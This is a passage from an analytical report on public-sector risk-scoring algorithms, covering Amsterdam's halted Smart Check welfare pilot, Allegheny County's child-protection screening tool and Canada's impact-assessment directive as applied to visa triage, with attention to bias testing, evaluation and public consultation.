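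The Lighthouse analysis is more convincing on performance because it separates right and wrong flags by group. However, European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the reporters sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned totals, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains. The reporters had to trust those totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. They still had far more access than outsiders usually get. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that few independent evaluations exist of the systems governments use in employment and welfare.

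Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low, which would explain the extra flags. The model was trained on data full of problem cases and was then used on ordinary applicants, most of whom had done nothing wrong. Raising the threshold would have been easy. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been due to chance.

### Why 1,600 applications could not settle the question

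Suppose the model wrongly flags 30 per cent of honest applicants in one group and 35 per cent in another. The rates in a pilot will differ from these because of who happens to apply. Researchers commonly want 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap that exists. They also test at the 5 per cent level, which means accepting a 5 per cent risk of finding a gap where there is none. The number of honest applicants needed in each group is then about

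*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.65) ÷ (0.35 − 0.30)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. The formula gives 1,372 honest applicants per group, and a slightly more exact version gives roughly 1,380. The city would therefore have needed about 2,760 honest applicants in two equal groups, but the whole pilot had fewer than 1,600 applications, honest or not.

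| Honest applicants in the two groups | Chance of detecting the gap |
|---|---|
| 1,380 and 1,380 | 80% |
| 800 and 800 | 57% |
| 1,200 and 400 | 46% |

Even if every applicant had been honest and the groups had been balanced, the pilot would have had a more than 40 per cent chance of missing a real five-percentage-point gap. The old process's rate was 7 per cent, so the true rates may have been lower, which would have made the test weaker still. Detecting the difference between a rate of 10 per cent in one group and a rate one-sixth higher in the other would take about 5,500 honest applicants in each group.

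The reporters' finding and the city's verdict are therefore compatible. Women in the pilot had a 22 per cent higher risk of a wrongful flag than men, but that alone does not show that the model would continue to treat women worse. With 800 honest people of each sex, wrongful flag rates of 30 per cent for men and 36.6 per cent for women would be strong evidence that it would. Rates of 10 per cent and 12.2 per cent also represent a 22 per cent higher risk for women, but a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in six.

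De Koning and others on the team wanted to continue testing for perhaps 12 months. At about 400 a month, that would have added 4,800 applications, enough to detect a five-point gap between men and women if the rates were near 30 per cent. But it would not have answered de Zwart's letter, because detecting the same gap for a group that makes up 5 per cent of applicants would require about 15,000 honest applicants, or roughly three years of applications.

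The alderman required the city to be certain of preventing unintended discrimination, a condition that no amount of testing could have met. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, considers it almost impossible to prevent discrimination in algorithms completely, and says that one can only really establish it after it has happened. A workable stop rule would have specified the largest tolerable gap between groups. Showing that a gap is smaller than five percentage points takes around 1,440 honest applicants in each group if the true rates are both 30 per cent.

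The local audit office had urged the executive to discuss with the city council how certain they should be that an algorithm is free of bias. The executive accepted the recommendation in its formal reply of 10 October, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023), and promised proposals for the first half of 2024. The alderman stopped Smart Check about six weeks later, before the proposals were due.

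### What the recipients' advice achieved

One reading of the 20 months between the Participation Council's advice and the alderman's decision is that officials simply overruled the people affected. The city kept developing the model, announced it in the register and used it on real applicants. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said the possibility of a discriminatory system was "precisely one of the reasons" for opposing the pilot.

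On openresearch.amsterdam, the city credits citizen participation with a crucial role in the model's development, because the Participation Council identified variables that could discriminate and the developers removed them before the pilot. The developers did remove them, which is more than many consultations achieve, but it is less clear how much this helped. Nobody has published a comparison of the model with and without those variables, and the piloted version still had the problems described above.

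The city also suggests that the recipients won in the end, because the elected politicians' concerns reflected theirs. The evidence for this is weaker. The alderman told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot showing "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. By then he had the pilot's results and the recommendation from de Zwart, who argued that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown enough need for it to justify that risk. The second argument resembles the Participation Council's complaint about proportion, but de Zwart had been advising the city informally since about 2021 and could easily have reached it independently.

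The pilot results would probably have led the city to stop the model even without the Participation Council, given how sensitive Dutch politicians were to the subject after the childcare scandal. Without the pilot, the council's advice probably wouldn't have stopped the model, because the city had already decided to continue despite it. The recipients did bring about changes to the model, and consulting them caused little delay, since the consultation took about six months and development continued throughout.

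### Whether stopping was a success

There is a good case that phased deployment exists so that a pilot can be stopped, though the people who build a system naturally regard its cancellation as a failure. Amsterdam discovered the problems after some 1,600 applications. It estimated the cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. If the projected savings had been real, they would have covered that in less than three months, so the experiment was a reasonable risk. De Koning described the attitude as wanting to "see if it was going to work". Robodebt, by contrast, continued for years after lawyers had warned that it might be unlawful.

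The pilot put real applicants at risk, which the city could have avoided with a second shadow run. If investigators had re-examined the flags on a few months of new applications without consequences for applicants, as they had done before, they would have had a good chance of seeing the extra flags and the reversed bias. Lighthouse Reports also writes that the model screened all incoming applications during the pilot. If so, the city limited how long the model ran but not how many applicants it screened in those months.

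The decision did not follow a fixed rule either. The team knew that the city would cancel the project if it could not correct the bias, but nobody had defined how much bias was too much. An alderman less worried about criticism could have granted the extra 12 months on the same inconclusive analysis. IJmker also raised the opportunity cost, recalling a colleague's suggestion that the city could have hired more people to have personal contact with residents.

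Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, raised the hardest objection to stopping it, which is that the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The model had wrongly flagged the same groups more often in the pilot. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold software to a higher standard than human officials. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated and said the Participation Council had always said so.

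A fair test would have compared the two methods on the same applications and kept the better one, or neither. The pilot could not have done this if the model replaced the caseworkers' screening. The alderman's decision is easier to defend on performance than on bias, because a model that flags more people than caseworkers do and finds problems no more reliably has failed at its main purpose, even if it is unbiased.

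### Back to the caseworkers

Bodaar has since ruled out using AI to evaluate welfare applications. The alderman described the current arrangements in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 letter to the city council. A person decides every application, and a second person checks the decision. The city also planned to pilot random checks alongside those prompted by suspicion, hoping to measure bias among its staff. This is a sound design, similar to Britain's control group, because investigators would examine some people whom no caseworker had singled out.

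There was reason to look for human bias. The same letter mentions an independent committee that was examining an anonymous report of racism in the department that handles benefits. From 2021 to 2023, the city received 301 complaints about how staff treated people. Only four complaints recorded since 2020 had the word "discrimination" in the subject description, but the city did not sort such complaints by type. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

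Amsterdam abolished the Participation Council before the final vote on Smart Check. The executive proposed the abolition on 12 December 2023, about two weeks after the alderman's announcement, and the city council agreed on 24 January. In its official gazette, Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) cited an evaluation that had found the system was not working properly. Despite the timing, there is no evidence that the advice on Smart Check influenced the decision. For the next year, the city was to consult organisations that represent recipients, without a standing council.

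Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) sets the rules for the replacement. The executive appoints the new Advisory Council's 6 to 12 members, and the council again has only advisory power. The executive must give it adequate information in time and explicitly weigh its advice, but may ignore advice that arrives after the deadline. The council has six weeks to respond to a request and can extend this once by up to four weeks. Former members of the Participation Council cannot join, which the city says gives other people a turn. The rule also excludes everyone who reviewed Smart Check as a member of the old council.

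## Allegheny County's child-protection score: consulted on, evaluated and kept

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has scored child-protection reports since August 2016. Unlike Amsterdam, which dropped its model after one pilot, the county has continued through two outside impact evaluations and years of criticism. It held public meetings and commissioned an ethics review before it started. Mistakes can do more harm here than in welfare screening, because a wrongly dismissed report can leave a child in danger, and an investigation can end with a family losing a child.

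### What the score predicts

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool estimates the chance that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years of a report of abuse or neglect. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), which runs the tool, explains it in a review of the research. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of every report of abuse or severe neglect. The tool is used only for the other reports, which the county may investigate or dismiss. These concern matters such as truancy, parents' drug use and less severe neglect, and made up 11,751 of 15,768 reports in 2017.

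The designers built the first version from nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), it used more than 100 factors from 21 sets of records, including past child-protection reports, publicly funded mental health and addiction treatment, and jail bookings. Race is not a factor, but the county acknowledges that others, such as criminal history, correlate with it. The treatment records don't include therapy that families pay for privately, so the county probably knows more about its poor residents than its rich ones.

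Suppose a teacher reports that a nine-year-old boy with a 13-year-old sister often comes to school hungry. The call screener enters everyone in the household, and the software gives each child a score from 1 to 20 and uses the higher one. Under the current rules, if that score is 18 or more and at least one child is under 16, the screener sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the form defaults to an investigation. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the screener sees "low-risk protocol" and the form defaults to dismissal. Otherwise the screener sees the number and the form has no default. Supervisors can override either default. Investigators never see the score, so it cannot influence what they conclude about the home.

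Supervisors often override the score. In the first version, which ran until November 2018, they dismissed 39 per cent of the reports in the top band, even though the county called that band "mandatory".

| Score band, first version | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory" | 61% |
| High | 47% |
| Medium | 42% |
| Low | 31% |
| No score | 23% |
| All reports | 41% |

In April 2017, about a tenth of the families had no score; the county held little more than their names, ages and addresses.

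The score is informative but far from certain. At launch, a child who later went into care had a higher score than one who did not about 70 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for a coin toss. (The county had first published a better figure, which turned out to rest on a fault in how the researchers had split their data.)

One objection is that the tool predicts what officials will do rather than whether a child is in danger. The county replies that removals depend on a judge, who hears lawyers for the parents, the child and the county. It also compared the scores with hospital records. Among children with the top score, 0.65 per cent had a hospital visit for self-inflicted injury or suicide, compared with 0.03 per cent of those with the lowest score. So the score tracks some real harm, though more than 99 per cent of the top-scoring children had no such visit.

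The case for the tool also rests on how staff performed without it. Screeners could already look up most of these records but struggled to make sense of them all during a call. They investigated 48 per cent of the lowest-risk reports, of which only 1 per cent led to a child entering care within two years, and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones.

### Meetings and an ethics review before launch

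In 2014 the county invited proposals for tools that would make better use of its data. It received 15 and hired a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology. The county chose the child-protection hotline only in mid-2015. Development cost $1.19 million, about a third of which paid for two outside evaluations that the county put out to tender before launch.

The county held six meetings about the project. Three, early on, were for funders and "key external stakeholders". The other three were open, and the county invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union. The open meetings covered the work so far, the timetable for introducing the tool and the results, so the county seems to have assumed that the tool would go ahead. The county says that feedback influenced the project throughout but gives no example of a change. This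 was consultation at most on Arnstein's ladder of participation, and nobody at the meetings could block anything.

Two academics, Tim Dare in Auckland and Eileen Gambrill at Berkeley, conducted the ethics review and found the tool ethically appropriate, mainly because it was more accurate than the existing practice. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, calls their analysis independent. But the designers' report, in the department's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), lists both reviewers as members of the consortium that won the contract. They might have reached the same verdict as outsiders, but a county that wanted to persuade sceptics should have hired someone else. The exchange was also published late, as the county's response, in the department's *Ethical Analysis*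 (2017), is dated March 2017, seven months after launch.

After that, the county made staged changes more to the model itself than to how widely it was used. The first version had also predicted whether someone would report the family again. The second, in December 2018, dropped that prediction because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse. It also stopped using public benefits records and added birth records (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, 2019). The county made these changes partly because some data sources had changed while the model was running. A third version was in use by July 2019. The county also changed the rules on defaults, partly in response to frontline staff.

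### What the evaluators measured

The consulting firm Hornby Zeller Associates studied the launch for *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018). It interviewed officials, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and the family court, and surveyed call screeners twice. In the second survey, 94 per cent of screeners said they understood what the score predicted, but only half were confident that it could assess risk, and 39 per cent used it always or almost always. These percentages are consistent with a group of 18 respondents, so each person would account for nearly six percentage points.

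Stanford University won the contract to study the tool's effects. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, compared about 31,000 children reported in the roughly 18 months before launch with about 34,000 reported afterwards. The county had decided against a randomised trial, mostly for practical reasons. The share of reports investigated did not rise significantly, but investigations more often led to an open case or a new report within 60 days, which suggests that screeners were choosing better. Children whose reports were dismissed were no less likely than before to be reported again. The evaluators found no gain in consistency among the 11 screeners who had handled many reports both before and after launch, but with so few screeners they could have detected only a very large change.

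The second evaluation, by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, added a comparison group of reports that the law requires the county to investigate, in which the tool plays no part. A change that also appears in this group probably has a cause other than the tool. According to the county's summary, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024), the share of investigated children for whom the county opened a case fell by 20 per cent, and by 18.4 per cent in the comparison group. Without the comparison group, the fall might have looked like a failure of the tool.

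The summary's account of removals is less careful. Removals fell significantly after reports on which the tool advised, while the smaller fall in the comparison group was not significant, and the county takes this as a sign that the tool helped. But this difference in significance does not establish that the two falls differ. The comparison group was also much smaller, which makes any change in it harder to detect. The "after" period ran from October 2019 to March 2021, so most of it was during the pandemic.

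None of this measures child safety directly. An older version of the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes improving child safety as the tool's "singular goal". Yet in 2024, eight years after launch, the department still listed evaluating the tool's effect on child safety as a future task.

### The dispute over race

The county's strongest claim is that the tool narrowed the gap between Black and white children, and it cites three analyses. The second had three authors, two of whom had helped to design the tool. The third analysis was a randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado.

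| Analysis | Reduction in the gap in investigations | Reduction in the gap in removals |
|---|---|---|
| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, second evaluation | 32% (not significant) | 100% (not significant) |
| Analysis with two of the designers | 46% | 73% |
| Trial in Larimer County, Colorado | 50% | Not reported |

In the analysis with the designers, the racial gap in investigation rates narrowed most for the highest-risk reports. For these reports, the county's investigation rate was 10.6 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children before the tool and 1.8 points higher afterwards.

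In the first Stanford evaluation, however, racial disparities in open cases shrank largely because more white children had cases opened. That is an improvement if those children needed help, but otherwise it only spreads unnecessary intervention more evenly.

Cheng and colleagues, critics of the tool, calculated in 2022 that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent racial disparity in investigation rates and that staff reduced it to 9 per cent. This seems to contradict the county's finding, but they compared staff who had the score with the score alone, while the county compared staff with and without the score. Both results can be right if staff and software together treat Black families more equally than either would separately. In that case, some of the credit the county gives the tool belongs to the staff's right to override it.

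Equal treatment at equal scores is also fair only if a score means the same for both groups. Up to the end of 2017, 47 per cent of Black children scored 15 or more, compared with 39 per cent of white children. If courts had been too ready to remove Black children in the past, a model that predicts removals would score Black children too high. The hospital comparison resolves this concern only if it holds for Black and white children separately.

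### How screeners treat the score

Ben Green doubts that human checkers catch software's mistakes, but he mentions Allegheny as an exception. The evidence comes from a fault in the first year that caused the software to display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners' decisions matched the correct scores, which the screeners had not seen, better than the wrong ones on their screens. The screeners were evidently also relying on other information, since they could read the family's records and hear the caller's account.

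Kawakami and colleagues found in later interviews, reported in 2022, that screeners did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them. Some reran the software with slightly altered details to work out its logic. Some felt pressure to follow the score, or did not want the extra work of disagreeing with it. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier survey, in which 89 per cent said they understood the data sources, though people may believe they understand a tool until someone asks them to explain it.

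*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) used a better method, verbatim transcripts of caseworkers discussing their cases. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said it gave too much weight to the past and did not account for context. They rarely changed a decision to match the score, but they did not object to such tools on principle. If Allegheny's staff behave the same way, the county has avoided rubber-stamping partly because its screeners often set the score aside, which also limits the good the score can do.

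### Criticism since the launch

The best-known early attack was Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* (2018), and the county published a reply. In 2022 Stapleton and colleagues held seven discussion groups with 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers, and most of the responses were negative. Participants saw the tool as an extension of surveillance, feared that it would perpetuate racism, and thought families should have more say. Some wanted the county to give the money to families instead. In its 2024 review, the department listed these objections and said they "did not appear justified", noting that the participants had not seen the evidence on racial gaps. That is a fair answer to the fear about racism, but the evidence has no bearing on whether the money would do more good if it went to families.

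Opposition had more effect in Oregon, which had modelled its screening tool on Allegheny's. PBS's *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* reports that the state dropped the tool after Senator Ron Wyden raised concerns about racial bias, though officials said they had long been considering a change.

Sally Ho and Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported in January 2023 that the US Justice Department was examining whether Allegheny's tool discriminated against disabled people. The county's 2024 review mentions no outcome. Outside researchers still describe the tool very differently than the county does. *The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) cites Eubanks, the Associated Press and a 2023 analysis by Gerchick and colleagues for the finding that the tool made bias against Black and disabled people worse. At the end of October 2026, the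 county's web page still described the tool as in use.

### The legibility trap

The extensive consultation left the basic plan unchanged, which Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, attribute to the way agencies record participation. They draw on the political scientist James Scott's idea of legibility, that states can only administer what they have first simplified into standard categories. An agency has to account for its consultation, so it keeps attendance counts, lists of themes and logs of comments, using categories it chose before anyone spoke. A request to protect data fits these categories more easily than a demand not to use the system at all, or the objection that the tool treats poverty as a danger to children. Pandey and Saxena call this the legibility trap because more thorough records built on the same categories would leave out the same things.

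Their example from Allegheny is the county's statement that it made community engagement a priority and held six meetings. The statement leaves out what people said at them. Hornby Zeller's evaluation does record one topic, whether the tool would collect new data about families, and the presenters' answer that it would use only data the county already had. Pandey and Saxena found no affected family named as a participant in any of the county's documents. The "external stakeholders" were people such as service providers, advocates, funders and a judge.

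Pandey and Saxena base their argument on discourse analysis, a close reading of how documents use language. They examined 22 documents: eight from Allegheny, seven about facial recognition in Detroit and seven about surveillance rules in Oakland. They noted whose voices each document included, which words it used for public input and for official decisions, where the public's views appeared, and what was missing. Both coded the documents and settled differences by discussion. They regard Oakland, where a privacy commission must review new surveillance technology, as a partial exception.

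Pandey and Saxena's rules called for one document from the community in each case, but all eight Allegheny documents come from the county or its contractors. The rules also allowed them to call something missing only if a source in their collection showed that people had said it. They rely on other research for families' views, including a 2019 study of affected communities by Brown and colleagues. Two of that study's authors, Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, had designed the tool, so the designers had heard from affected people by then, whatever the county's files show. Official documents can't show everything an agency's staff learned or how it influenced them.

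The record does include some of the most awkward objections. The department's 2024 review, which appears to be one of the eight documents, repeats the complaint about surveillance and the proposal to spend the money on families. The department took both from an academic study rather than its own meetings, treated them mainly as a problem of public confidence, and did not change the tool in response.

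Detroit offers similar evidence. In September 2020 the activist Tawana Petty told the city council that the police were using racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. A councillor replied that victims of crime wanted every available tool, and the council renewed the contract. Pandey and Saxena argue that the council treated a protest against injustice as a mere preference, which it could then outweigh. It is at least as plausible that the councillors understood Petty and disagreed. Amsterdam also recorded its Participation Council's advice to stop and then overruled it.

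A weaker version of the argument still holds. If an agency reports only the number of meetings, nobody can tell that people asked it to abandon the project, and it never has to explain why it refused. Pandey and Saxena suggest that agencies publish such demands and bear the burden of proving that a system should go ahead. Publishing the demands would take almost no effort, but the burden of proof requires someone with the authority to decide that the agency's proof is inadequate.

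### Why agencies seldom ask affected families

Officials themselves give more mundane explanations. For *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people, mostly managers or developers, at three unnamed American agencies. Several wanted to involve the public but did not know whom to contact or how to build trust. One manager thought sessions should also be held outside office hours, and said the agency was still discussing whether it could pay people for their time. A second manager had watched people without technical training sit through meetings they could not follow. Another employee had seen well-meaning analysts fail to understand what residents were telling them.

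Evening meetings, modest payments and a good chairperson would solve much of this. One of the agencies already took advice from a committee that included parent advocates and people who had been in foster care. Sharing power with the community is harder. One employee said that letting the community drive some decisions "still feels a little foreign". Another complained that the agency built models to predict outcomes that mattered to the agency and not to the people it served, and said colleagues were tired of hearing this complaint.

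Similarly, developers asked frontline staff to test tools that were nearly finished, when it was too late to question what the model should predict or whether staff could ignore it. One worker said that colleagues put little effort into the testing, perhaps because they were short of time or afraid of offending the developers.

One manager described a tool for child-maltreatment reports that an agency dropped before it went into use, because a director opposed it. The director had asked what the tool would have done to her own family, since she belonged to a minority, had been a teenage parent and had dealt with child services herself. The manager thought she was wrong and that the software would have rated her as very low risk, and perhaps it would have. But her objection was much like those of the parents in Stapleton's discussion groups, and it succeeded because she was a director.

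These interviews probably understate the obstacles, because only three of the 19 agencies the researchers approached took part, and those three were presumably more open to outsiders than the rest. It is also uncertain how much agencies would gain by overcoming these obstacles. Saxena, Chambers and colleagues (2025) favour participation, but acknowledge in *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* that there is limited evidence that it leads to more responsible systems.

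### Whether consultation lowered opposition

In Allegheny, consultation seems to have satisfied the people it reached. The outside organisations that Hornby Zeller interviewed in December 2016 appreciated the county's efforts to inform them and felt positive about the tool. The consultation probably caused little delay, since the county held the meetings and the ethics review during the two years it needed to hire the designers and build the model.

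The public criticism came mostly from 2018 onwards, and largely from people the county had not consulted, so its timing does not show that consultation only postponed opposition. No one appears to have surveyed affected families before the launch, and they may already have opposed the tool by the time researchers asked them. The tool also drew criticism because it was well known as the first of its kind, and because the county published far more about it than most agencies do, which gave critics plenty of material.

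In 2024 the department planned to train screeners better, give them feedback on their overrides, display the scores more clearly and keep the public informed. Its review had recorded the request that affected families take more part in decisions about such tools, but the department did not include this among its planned tasks.

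## Canada's impact assessment rule and the sorting of visa applications

Allegheny County decided for itself what to review and whom to ask before launching its tool, whereas Canada's federal government has a standing rule for its departments, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. A department scores the risks of its own system on a questionnaire, publishes the result before using the system, and takes the precautions the directive requires for that score.

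### Which systems the rule covers

The rule applies to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020. It binds about 97 institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The tax agency, the armed forces and national security systems are exempt. The rule also does not cover provinces or cities, so a Canadian city could introduce a version of Amsterdam's Smart Check without completing the questionnaire.

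Within the 97 institutions, the rule covers software that makes or supports a decision affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, even if an officer makes the final decision. Covered uses include producing a risk score, summarising a client's file and sorting applications by complexity, but not applying a clear legal test, such as a minimum age.

The rule covers a pilot as soon as its output affects a real client. It appears not to cover a shadow run, because the guide excludes tests whose results are not used in decisions. It covers a system from before April 2020 only if the department changes it significantly, for example by using it on a new group of people.

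### From answers to an impact level

The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which oversees the directive. It contains 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 questions about what the department has done to address the risks, worth up to 77 points. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of those 77 points, it deducts 15 per cent from its risk score; otherwise, the risk score stays the same.

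Suppose a federal department builds software that scores benefit applications for possible fraud. The points in the last column are invented.

| Part | What the questions cover | Maximum | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, and whether clients belong to disadvantaged groups | 22 | 12 |
| System | What the software can do and who built it | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | Whether it is explainable and whether it keeps learning | 15 | 8 |
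| Decision | The kind of decision it makes or supports | 8 | 6 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health and income, and whether they are reversible | 52 | 28 |
| Data | Personal information, security and data quality | 55 | 32 |
| Total | | 169 | 95 |

A score of 95 is 56 per cent of the maximum, which puts the system at Level III. Level I runs up to 25 per cent, Level II from 26 to 50, Level III from 51 to 75, and Level IV from 76 to 100. If the department also earns 62 of the 77 points for precautions, its score falls to about 81, or 48 per cent, and the system drops to Level II. Under the 2023 text of the directive, a person must make the final decision at Level III, but at Level II the software may reject an applicant by itself.

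A tool that helps manage the workload of employment insurance recalculations scored 30 points for risk and 29 for precautions, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. The precautions score was well below the 80 per cent needed to earn the deduction. Even without the deduction, 30 risk points is 18 per cent on the present scale, which is Level I, so the department did not have to arrange a peer review or tell claimants about the software.

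The scoring has a serious weakness, because the instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This denies them credit on questions about precautions, but makes a system look safer on questions about risk. Peer reviewers are supposed to check the answers first, but only systems at Level II or above need a reviewer, so a department that wrongly scores its system at Level I avoids the check most likely to reveal the mistake. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, also warns that errors in such scores, or misreadings of them, can create risks of their own.

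### What each level requires

The requirements below come from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Requirement | How it changes with the level |
|---|---|
| Notice | None at Level I; a plain-language notice at Level II; a published description of the system as well at Levels III and IV |
| Peer review | None at Level I; at least one expert at Levels II and III; at least two at Level IV |
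| Human decision | Optional at Levels I and II; a person makes the final decision at Levels III and IV |
| Explanation | A general explanation online at the lowest level; an individual one for each refusal at the higher levels |
| Approval | No special approval at Levels I and II; the department's most senior official at Level III; the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, at Level IV |

Some duties apply at every level. Departments must consult their lawyers from the concept stage, which addresses a fault in Robodebt that trials could not have exposed. They must also test for bias, monitor outcomes on a schedule, tell people how to challenge a decision, and publish information on how well the system works.

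The Secretariat has amended the directive since 2023, so details in the table may have changed. Its November 2024 draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff override the software, and use those records to correct problems. It also proposed that, before using a system, departments send the Secretariat a summary of how it meets the rules. The questionnaire's May 2026 instructions cite section numbers that do not fully match either the 2023 text or the draft, so the final wording probably differs from both.

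### The public's part in an assessment

The 2023 directive gives affected people no formal role before launch. Four of the questionnaire's questions are about consultation, and they can earn a department 10 of the 77 points for precautions. A department that consulted nobody could still earn the other 67 points, or 87 per cent of the total, and so qualify for the 15 per cent deduction.

The department also chooses its own peer reviewers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) recommends involving affected groups "where possible" and allows reviewers from advocacy groups and trade unions. It treats earlier work on a system as a possible conflict of interest, so Allegheny's two ethics reviewers would have had trouble qualifying. Reviewers, most of whom are experts rather than clients, have only advisory power. The department can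 reject their recommendations, ideally with published reasons, and may publish a summary instead of the full review.

Departments publish the final results of the assessment, not a draft for comment. This counts only as "informing" on Arnstein's ladder of participation, though a department may choose to consult people earlier.

### How the visa software sorts applications

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the immigration department, uses software to sort applications for temporary resident visas from people who want to visit Canada. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) and IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* describe the main steps:

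1. The software looks for routine applications, such as those from certain people whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years.
2. It approves the eligibility of routine applicants, meaning that it accepts that they meet the conditions for a visit.
3. It sorts the other applications by complexity and sends them to officers, who judge eligibility themselves.
4. An officer checks whether each applicant is admissible and makes the final decision.

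A woman who visited her sister in Toronto three years ago might pass the second step without an officer studying her bank statements, while a first-time visitor with the same savings might have to wait for an officer. The software can approve eligibility but cannot refuse anyone or recommend refusal. The directive's 2023 text would have permitted more automation for this Level II system.

IRCC began with China and India because of the volume of applications. IRCC's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary* dates the first pilot, on online applications from China, to 2018. *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, a post on the lawyer's blog Meurrens on Immigration, dates it to 2017, followed the next year by use on all applications from China and a pilot in India. Nalbandian's *Using Machine Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2021) records that the department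 had three such systems by 2020, one for online applications from China and two for applications from India.

On 24 January 2022 the department extended the software to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada. The software had sorted more than a million applications since 2018 and was assessing routine ones 87 per cent faster, according to IRCC (2022). That October the department introduced a similar tool for visitor records, as IRCC announced.

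The deployment was phased, but for the first four years the people exposed to any mistakes were applicants from two countries. Starting with those countries made technical sense because of their volume of applications, since a model needs many past cases to learn from. But good results there would not show how well the software worked for applicants from, say, Nigeria or Brazil, whose documents and travel histories may differ.

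### What the published assessment contains

The department released its assessment on 21 January 2022, three days before it announced the worldwide extension, according to the Open Government Portal. It released the assessment for visitor records on 7 October, five days before the announcement about those records. Both dates fit a rule of publication before use, but neither gave outsiders enough time to find a fault and persuade the department to correct it.

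The peer review that the department published with the visa assessment was even older. The National Research Council, a federal research body, wrote it in 2018, before the directive existed and when the software covered at most China and India. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* acknowledges that the review does not cover everything the directive asks departments to consider. The review may still help readers assess the model's design, but it cannot show that the model works for applicants from countries added four years later.

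*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) examines both documents. The assessment places the system at Level II and rates its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", mainly because the software only sorts applications and gives positive answers. It lists consultations with academics, immigration lawyers and the federal privacy commissioner's office. It also describes bias tests, audit trails and a record of overrides, but repeatedly notes that many of these materials are not public. Only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long written answer, so the assessment explains little about which details make an application complex.

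The peer review describes the model as a decision tree, which sorts each application through a series of simple tests. The reviewers praised its transparency but recommended trying more complex models. The department kept decision trees because they are easier to explain, a reasonable choice for a system whose results officials may have to defend. Refusals were a small share of past decisions, so a model could have looked accurate by predicting that nearly everyone would qualify. The developers reduced this problem by training the model on fewer of the approvals, a method called under-sampling.

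According to the assessment, officers do not see the sorting rules or the software's analysis. As with Britain's hidden scores, this should limit automation bias. But an officer who receives an application whose eligibility is still undecided may infer that the software did not consider it routine. The random control group in Britain's queue makes that inference harder. A similar sample in Canada would also show how often officers would have refused people whom the software approved.

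### What applicants understood

In September 2025, Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration to learn how applicants saw the process. Software grouped the posts into 42 topics, three of which dealt specifically with visitor visas. The researchers read the posts on those topics closely and found three gaps between the official account and the applicants' experience.

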